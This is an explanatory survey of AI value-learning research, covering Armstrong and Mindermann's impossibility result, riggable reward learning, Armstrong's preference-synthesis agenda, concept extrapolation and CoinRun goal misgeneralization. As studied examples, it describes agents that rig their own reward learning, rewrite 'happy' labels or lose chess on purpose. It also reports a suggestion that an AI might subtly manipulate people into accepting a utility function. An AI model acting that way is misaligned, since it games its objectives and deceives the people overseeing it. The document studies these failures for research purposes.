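An AI might do better by examining the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats everything except one unlikely hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. These opposite reward functions lead to the same action. If her brain ran a program with a step labelled "estimate from cards", an observer could tell which explanation was right. But human brains have no such labels, and even if they did, someone would have to establish that the step means what its label suggests.

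Sometimes even knowing an agent's full program is not enough to determine what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that starts by pressing one button and switches to a second, or back again, each time an outsider presses a button marked X. Pressing X might be coercive brain surgery on an agent that likes the first button, or it might remove an annoying social obligation from an agent that always preferred the second. It might also simply change which button gives the agent pleasure.

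Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan asked Rohin Shah whether learning both planner and reward was "literally impossible", and Shah agreed that it was, without additional assumptions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse reinforcement learning and the state of AI alignment with Rohin Shah*, he had described his research as a search for weaker assumptions that would still allow reasonable inferences. One method, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first try, starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors and then adjusts it to fit the person.

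*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) goes further and learns from examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. This avoids the theorem, but whoever supplies the rewards also supplies the normative assumptions. The paper also reviews the result that, when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the planner can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

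Large language models offer the most practical way around the problem. They learn from a huge number of remarks about temptation, regret and bad decisions, and a model asked about the customer would probably answer that she likes cake and finds it hard to resist. But writing is also behaviour, and we can treat "I wish I hadn't ordered that" as evidence of a mistake only if we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Developers who train a model to act on such remarks make this assumption, even if they don't state it.

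*Why we need a theory of human values* was Armstrong's earlier, general reply to practical methods of inferring preferences. What people say, what they choose and what they later regret usually indicate the same preferences, but in extreme situations they may not, and choosing between them would require a definition of human values. He argued that the methods fail in ordinary situations too. For example, some of the Chicago White Sox baseball team were trying to lose in 1919. That example is a weaker objection to using a language model, because its training data includes accounts of the White Sox. Extreme situations are still a problem, because nobody has written about them from experience.

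### Armstrong and Shah on ambitious value learning

Shah included Armstrong's summary in *Value Learning*, a series of posts on whether *ambitious value learning* is feasible. Ambitious value learning means learning from human behaviour a utility function that a very capable AI could safely maximise. An AI that only imitates people can copy their mistakes too, but one meant to do better than them has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

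Shah accepted the theorem and doubted that any fixed model of human mistakes would be accurate, because people are too complicated. He did not think making the AI uncertain about the utility function would help either, because once it had all the evidence, it would maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function that may be wrong. He leaned towards the view that AI systems should not explicitly maximise expected utility.

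Armstrong, by contrast, told the commenters that he wanted to keep inverse reinforcement learning and get around the "big impossibility result" he had found. In his 2019 research agenda, he tries to spell out the missing assumptions. Shah's approach makes mistakes less harmful, because an AI that is not maximising one function does not push a small error to its extreme. But the approach still needs assumptions, since a helpful AI has to decide which of a person's words and actions to take seriously.

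### What theorists can now recover

Most of the theoretical work of 2025 and 2026 addresses the narrower question of how much of the reward function an observer can recover when the planner is more or less known. Even then, the observer cannot recover all of it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", which is roughly a bonus for entering a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it. The customer might feel a thrill on walking into the café and an equal disappointment on walking out, and still order the same things.

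Watching the same person in several environments helps an observer infer what she wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the effects of actions differ enough between the environments, the learned reward will also work in new ones, even if the observer cannot identify it completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward transfers about as well as the person performs. But the person has to choose with some randomness, because how often she picks something else shows how strongly she prefers her favourite, so the result does not cover the customer who orders cake every time.

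A good fit does not show that the assumed planner is the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that one standard model of noisy choice can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the reward it recovers need not be the person's own. The person's beliefs are also unknown, since the customer may order the cake because she thinks it contains no sugar. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore asks which actions remain possible when an observer cannot determine an agent's model of the world. None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the positive results assume that a person pursues her goals with at most modest errors, which excludes the reversed pair.

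### When the learner can choose what it learns

One possible normative assumption is that people want whatever they say they want when asked. But an AI that acts while it is still learning can influence their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions a program that earns a reward when the user types the correct password, and so has a reason to reveal the password while asking for it.

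Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother and gets 10. The child has learned nothing, because it picked the goal by picking the parent. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner can shift the expected result of the process in this way.

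A riggable process can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be made to produce this kind of certain loss by relabelling its reward functions.

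A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of what the agent has done and seen, and the sum is over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward function is correct in that environment. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent reveals what both think.

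Now suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is *unriggable*, meaning no policy changes its expected result. It is still influenceable, because the outcome depends on whom the child asks when the parents disagree.

In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses.

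Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected rewards, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process leads to the same best behaviour, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process ensures that the agent learns its goal from facts, but someone still has to choose the right facts for it to learn from.

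Their fix uses a counterfactual, much as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

They tested this in a small grid, using Q-learning. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and until then it treats each career as half right. The counterfactual agent pursues whichever career the mother would name if it went straight to her. The experimenters also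 treated her answer as correct when scoring both agents.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

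In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walks back for the money. In the second, it avoids both parents, because either would make it a doctor, and takes money that turns out to be worthless. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer. The third comparison favours the counterfactual agent, since the experimenters scored both agents by the mother's answer. The first two results do not depend on that choice, because the parents agree in the second case and the detour in the first wastes moves whichever career is right.

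A drawback of the repair is that its designers must define "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with corrigibility, because if people can still correct what an AI is learning, the AI has a reason to influence their corrections. As a compromise, they suggest looking for a process that is almost unriggable but that people can still change as it runs.

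## Constructing a person's preferences and extending them to new situations

If behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants, an AI's designers must decide what other evidence to use and what to do when the evidence conflicts. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda addresses both questions by proposing a procedure for turning one person's preferences at one time into a single utility function, U_H. He gave this approach at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and was 95% sure that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

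### From mental models to a utility function

The procedure starts from *partial preferences*, which are a person's judgements, within their own mental model of a situation, that one option is better than another. The options differ in only one respect, as in "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Each partial preference has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels it.

Mental models are inside the brain, so the theorem about behaviour does not rule out learning from them. But the AI still has to work out which pattern of brain activity means "rich", which is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong suggests checking whether the pattern predicts something in the outside world, such as the person's bank balance. This check needs care, because a contrived enough pattern will match almost anything.

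A person has only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the AI also counts the judgements she would make if someone asked her a short hypothetical question. The question has to be short because a long conversation can create preferences she didn't have. The AI gives less weight to her answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.

Next, the AI groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered, so that a fear of being mugged becomes a dislike of violence and theft in general. It puts the results on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to combine them, can raise or lower the weights.

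Suppose the café customer prefers cake to fruit, with a weight of 3, and health to illness, with a weight of 2. Her utility function is then

U_H = 3 × enjoyment + 2 × health

She also has a meta-preference for caring more about her health than about treats. Suppose it is strong enough to move one unit of weight from enjoyment to health.

| Habit | Enjoyment | Health | U_H before the meta-preference | U_H after it |
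|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake every day | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cake on Fridays | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| No cake | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Cake every day scores highest until the meta-preference changes the weights, after which cake on Fridays does. If the meta-preference were a vague wish that moved a tenth of a unit, cake every day would still score higher, by 2.9 to 2.84. Armstrong wants weak meta-preferences to have this little influence. He also expects adding preferences together to produce compromises like the Friday cake. His own example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

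The procedure also corrects false beliefs. If the customer orders cake only because she thinks it contains no sugar, the AI keeps her preference for health and steers her away from the cake.

Some meta-preferences would cause problems if they applied to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it would keep increasing its own weight. Armstrong therefore lets each meta-preference affect only those below it in an ordering.

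### Why Armstrong says "synthesise"

Armstrong describes human values as changeable, manipulable, underdefined and contradictory. He thinks it would be dangerous to assume that a true utility function exists to be found, because nobody has a method for finding it. His procedure instead constructs a utility function, and he aims for a result that is adequate rather than elegant. One commenter went further, saying that U_H exists only in the AI's model of the person, so the AI has no "actual preferences" to check it against. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he spoke of synthesis.

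The construction depends on normative assumptions. The main one, which Armstrong openly says is a choice, is that preferences are the judgements inside a person's mental models. He also assumes that a quick answer reveals more than an answer reached after long persuasion, and that people's views on unfamiliar situations deserve less weight, even when people feel certain of them. Adding up the weighted preferences assumes that more of one good thing can make up for less of another. He chose a utility function as the end product because it is more likely than other kinds of goal to stay the same when an AI modifies itself.

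U_H is also not a moral ideal. A bigoted person will have a bigoted U_H, except where the bigotry rests on factual mistakes. Combining different people's functions is a separate step. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding them together, but notes that many people have preferences about how others behave and what others believe.

### Would it capture what people care about?

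A commenter on the agenda asked how anyone could be confident that even a perfect version of the synthesis would capture what people care about. Armstrong replied that much of the agenda is an argument that it would, though more research was needed. His main argument is that the procedure uses all of a person's preferences, including those against disasters. If the person's views on pain and autonomy somehow combined into a reason to kill everyone, their strong preference against killing everyone would counteract that.

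Armstrong also argues that an AI with only a rough version of U_H would avoid any failure that people can easily recognise, such as ending all human contact because it is sometimes painful. As the commenter observed, this works only if the ideal U_H is a good definition of what people want, which was the original question.

Another objection was to the step that extends preferences to new situations. Someone who values happy experiences may not know how to tell which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend preferences. He now agreed that it could not yet do this, and said the difficulty belonged under symbol grounding, which moves the problem to another part of the agenda but doesn't make it easier.

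People might also reject U_H just because a machine had produced it. Armstrong suggested involving them in constructing it. He added that if its makers were confident that U_H was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this manipulation would trust the AI even less. Manipulating people this way also fits badly with Armstrong's own work on learners that influence what they learn.

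*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the starting point, arguing that they fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of values and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If the customer visits a sick friend instead of going to a party, a ranking records her choice but not her belief that not visiting would have been disloyal. The mental models Armstrong uses contain such concepts, but the concepts are lost when the AI adds everything up.

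He had given Filan part of an answer two years earlier in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of AXRP. He said that most people have no defined exchange rate between the Mona Lisa and human lives, and that it could be set in several ways, few of which lead to a world without art or people. So he accepts that the exact rate is arbitrary and expects most reasonable rates to give a good outcome. That is plausible when people can have some of each, but less so when they must give one up entirely.

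*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* is more sympathetic, but compares the agenda to early work on image recognition. Researchers spent years designing by hand the features a program should look for, until much larger models did better with almost no hand-designed parts. AI researchers call this pattern the bitter lesson. When another reader made a similar comparison, Armstrong accepted that such methods might learn how people understand one another, given the right data, but said they would not settle what people want where their preferences are undefined. Language models have since learned a great deal about human preferences without hand-designed parts, which supports the critic's view of how to collect preferences, though Armstrong's point about undefined preferences still stands.

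The critic also distrusts the use of meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Armstrong had already invented an example of this.

### Seven reasonable steps to the end of all life

The example was aimed at *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong imagines a series of improved versions of himself:

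1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to favour humans over other sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 cannot define sentience clearly, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life just as unclear, because of things like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
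6. Armstrong 6 finds some art in everything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep whatever remains in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He does not favor the last version's values for having developed from his own, and he says that knowing where the path leads is a reason to change it.

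One commenter compared this to an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The man would be rejecting a good conclusion because it seemed absurd to him. Another commenter imagined showing the seven steps to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it, and its owner cannot answer.

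The 2019 agenda offers some protection, because it uses the preferences a person has now and does not let an improved version of her start the process again. A wish to be more altruistic only increases the weight of her existing altruism. But this also leaves little room for moral growth, which Armstrong admits he found hard to accommodate.

In the discussion of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, a 2022 post, he gave a different answer. He said that CEV extrapolates a person, whereas his newer approach extrapolates the concepts that a person's values depend on. This avoids having to predict what an idealised Armstrong would think. But it doesn't avoid the seven steps, because they also work as a series of extensions of one concept. A commenter on the original post pointed out that the definition of "others" grows from step to step.

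### When concepts come apart

The underlying problem, which Armstrong calls *model splintering*, occurs when the concepts an AI relies on stop applying clearly in a new situation. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept sensibly from the situations where the AI learned it to new ones. In the interview with Filan, he placed all such changes on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other are changes in the basic theory of what exists, as when relativity replaced Newton's physics and physicists had to rework their concept of mass.

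His simplest example is an AI that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling one has "sad", and the AI earns a reward for the happy pictures. It then gains the ability to change the text, and produces an unsmiling face labelled "happy". Because the face and the word always matched in the training data, the AI couldn't learn from it which one the reward was for. An AI that extrapolates well first notices that the two no longer match and keeps both possibilities as candidates. It can then ask a person which one is right, or be careful and make only smiling faces labelled "happy".

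Even simple data contains a huge number of candidate features. In another test, each image shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is also a feature that would sort the images correctly. Armstrong learned from such experiments that an AI can use new, unlabelled images to tell which of these distinctions matter. If it sees many images with a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features.

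He also described a mathematical version. A model of the world consists of a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features f might be pressure, temperature and volume, and the ideal gas law says which combinations to expect. A newer model describes the gas as an arrangement g of bouncing atoms, and a translation gives the pressure, temperature and volume for each arrangement. The newer model is a pure refinement of the old one if

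Q(f) = Σ P(g)

Here Q is the old distribution, P is the new one, and the sum is over all the arrangements that translate to f. The two sides can agree when there is one type of atom, but may differ when there are several. A difference reveals an error in the old model, and its size measures how well the two models correspond. An AI could translate a reward function between models in the same way.

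Armstrong was not sure that this formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. It is so general that he could easily invent cases where extrapolation succeeds and cases where it fails. It provides a single mathematical language for describing even radical changes in an AI's picture of the world, but it does not determine which extension of a value is right.

### Whether an extrapolation is unique

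Sometimes a concept has only one real successor. Armstrong thinks this is common in physics because the underlying laws turned out to be simple. Even so, temperature already has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, but he thinks they would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive.

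Armstrong's favourite example of extending values successfully is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote those words did not intend that result, but he sees a fairly straight line between the two. The seven Armstrongs also follow a fairly straight line. Most people can tell which line ends well, but they use their present values to judge this, and an AI would need those values or a substitute.

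Filan pressed the point with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows to a new length almost every day. Suppose Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that he will go on wanting it. Another is that he will want it only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and then want a low balance. Both fit everything he has done so far. Armstrong had suggested combining the candidates cautiously, but these two are exact opposites once the blockchain reaches that length, so no compromise satisfies both.

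Armstrong replied that strange candidates tend to cancel out, since for every one in which a value reverses, there is another in which it doubles. Filan answered that averaging a value with its opposite gives zero, so the AI would end up caring about nothing. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, though he did not want to rely on it too much, and pointed out that other human values do not suddenly reverse. He also said that people would say they didn't want such a reversal if asked, and that this counts as evidence, given some assumptions about how statements relate to values.

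This is much the same problem as the reversed pair in the theorem with Mindermann, except that the reversal is in the future. It also has the same solution, a very reasonable normative assumption. Concept extrapolation needs people's meta-preferences to rule out absurd candidates, so it does not replace the 2019 agenda. Armstrong nevertheless considers choosing among candidates the smaller problem. He told Filan that most of the problem is already solved if an AI is hesitating between happy people and videos of happy people.

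Armstrong also connected concept extrapolation to his early work. He sees corrigibility as an extrapolation of the concept of a well-intentioned assistant. His indifference methods replace one utility function with another, whereas concept extrapolation tries to let a goal develop as the AI learns.

### Aligned AI and the coin

In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from March 2022, Armstrong called value extrapolation necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. Aligned AI aimed to have an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values". Rebecca Gorman explained why they had founded the company. She used to ask Armstrong how safety research would get into real AI systems, and when he said that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She compared their planned product to bridge-design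 software, which sells without any legal requirement because engineers want their bridges to stay up.

Some readers of the founding post were sceptical, and one complained that it did not explain what had changed to make the problem solvable. When asked how he would know he had solved it, Armstrong compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the Moon. NASA could point to the smaller problems it had solved and to a plan that engineers had tried to find flaws in. For value extrapolation, he wanted evidence such as an AI that successfully ran a school from a list of moral principles, along with a much better theory and serious attempts to break the method.

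The company's best-known result is on a much smaller problem, the simple video game CoinRun, in which a character avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that if the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, agents learn to go right, and many run past the coin when it is somewhere else.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their own agent used ACE, the company's proprietary "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". After the same kind of training, it explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, going right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the full version, a person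 looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

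Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than four-fold improvement, because ACE beat the simple program by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Its behaviour is better evidence than its score. In one level, both agents jump over the coin. ACE then goes back for it, while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall.

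Part of the improvement may come from practice on the new levels, which the standard agent did not get. A fairer comparison would have given both agents the same practice. The highest score in the published experiment also depended on a person's answer, although Kahn (2023), in a news report for Fortune, described ACE as testing its candidate goals against the new data until it found one that fitted. In *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants*, Armstrong wrote that the company also had methods that needed no human feedback, which he left for a later post.

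When designers know what will change, an easier remedy is to vary it in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also tries to solve the problem through the choice of training levels, using mazes in which a mouse may learn to seek a corner instead of the cheese. ACE is meant for changes that nobody thought to include in training, but it still needed 50 examples of the new situation. Armstrong told Kahn that he wanted to reduce this to zero, which is what a self-driving car would need when it first meets a pedestrian outside a crossing.

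One game with two obvious candidate goals is also weak evidence about human values, where the right candidate may never appear on the list. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that asking for help consistently improved the results of standard CoinRun agents. But when the decision to ask depended on an agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The coin did not seem to be represented in that internal state at all, and an agent that has not registered the coin cannot ask whether it is the goal.

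A reader of Armstrong's post argued that any AI able to do science, and so to become really dangerous, would notice both candidates and experiment to find out which was correct. That would solve the problem of producing candidates. But an AI that already wants to move right has no reason to run the experiment, even if it knows its makers wanted it to get the coin.

Armstrong promised in the same post that ACE would soon be available for testing, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it. His 2025 GPT-4o study with Gorman was about a different problem.
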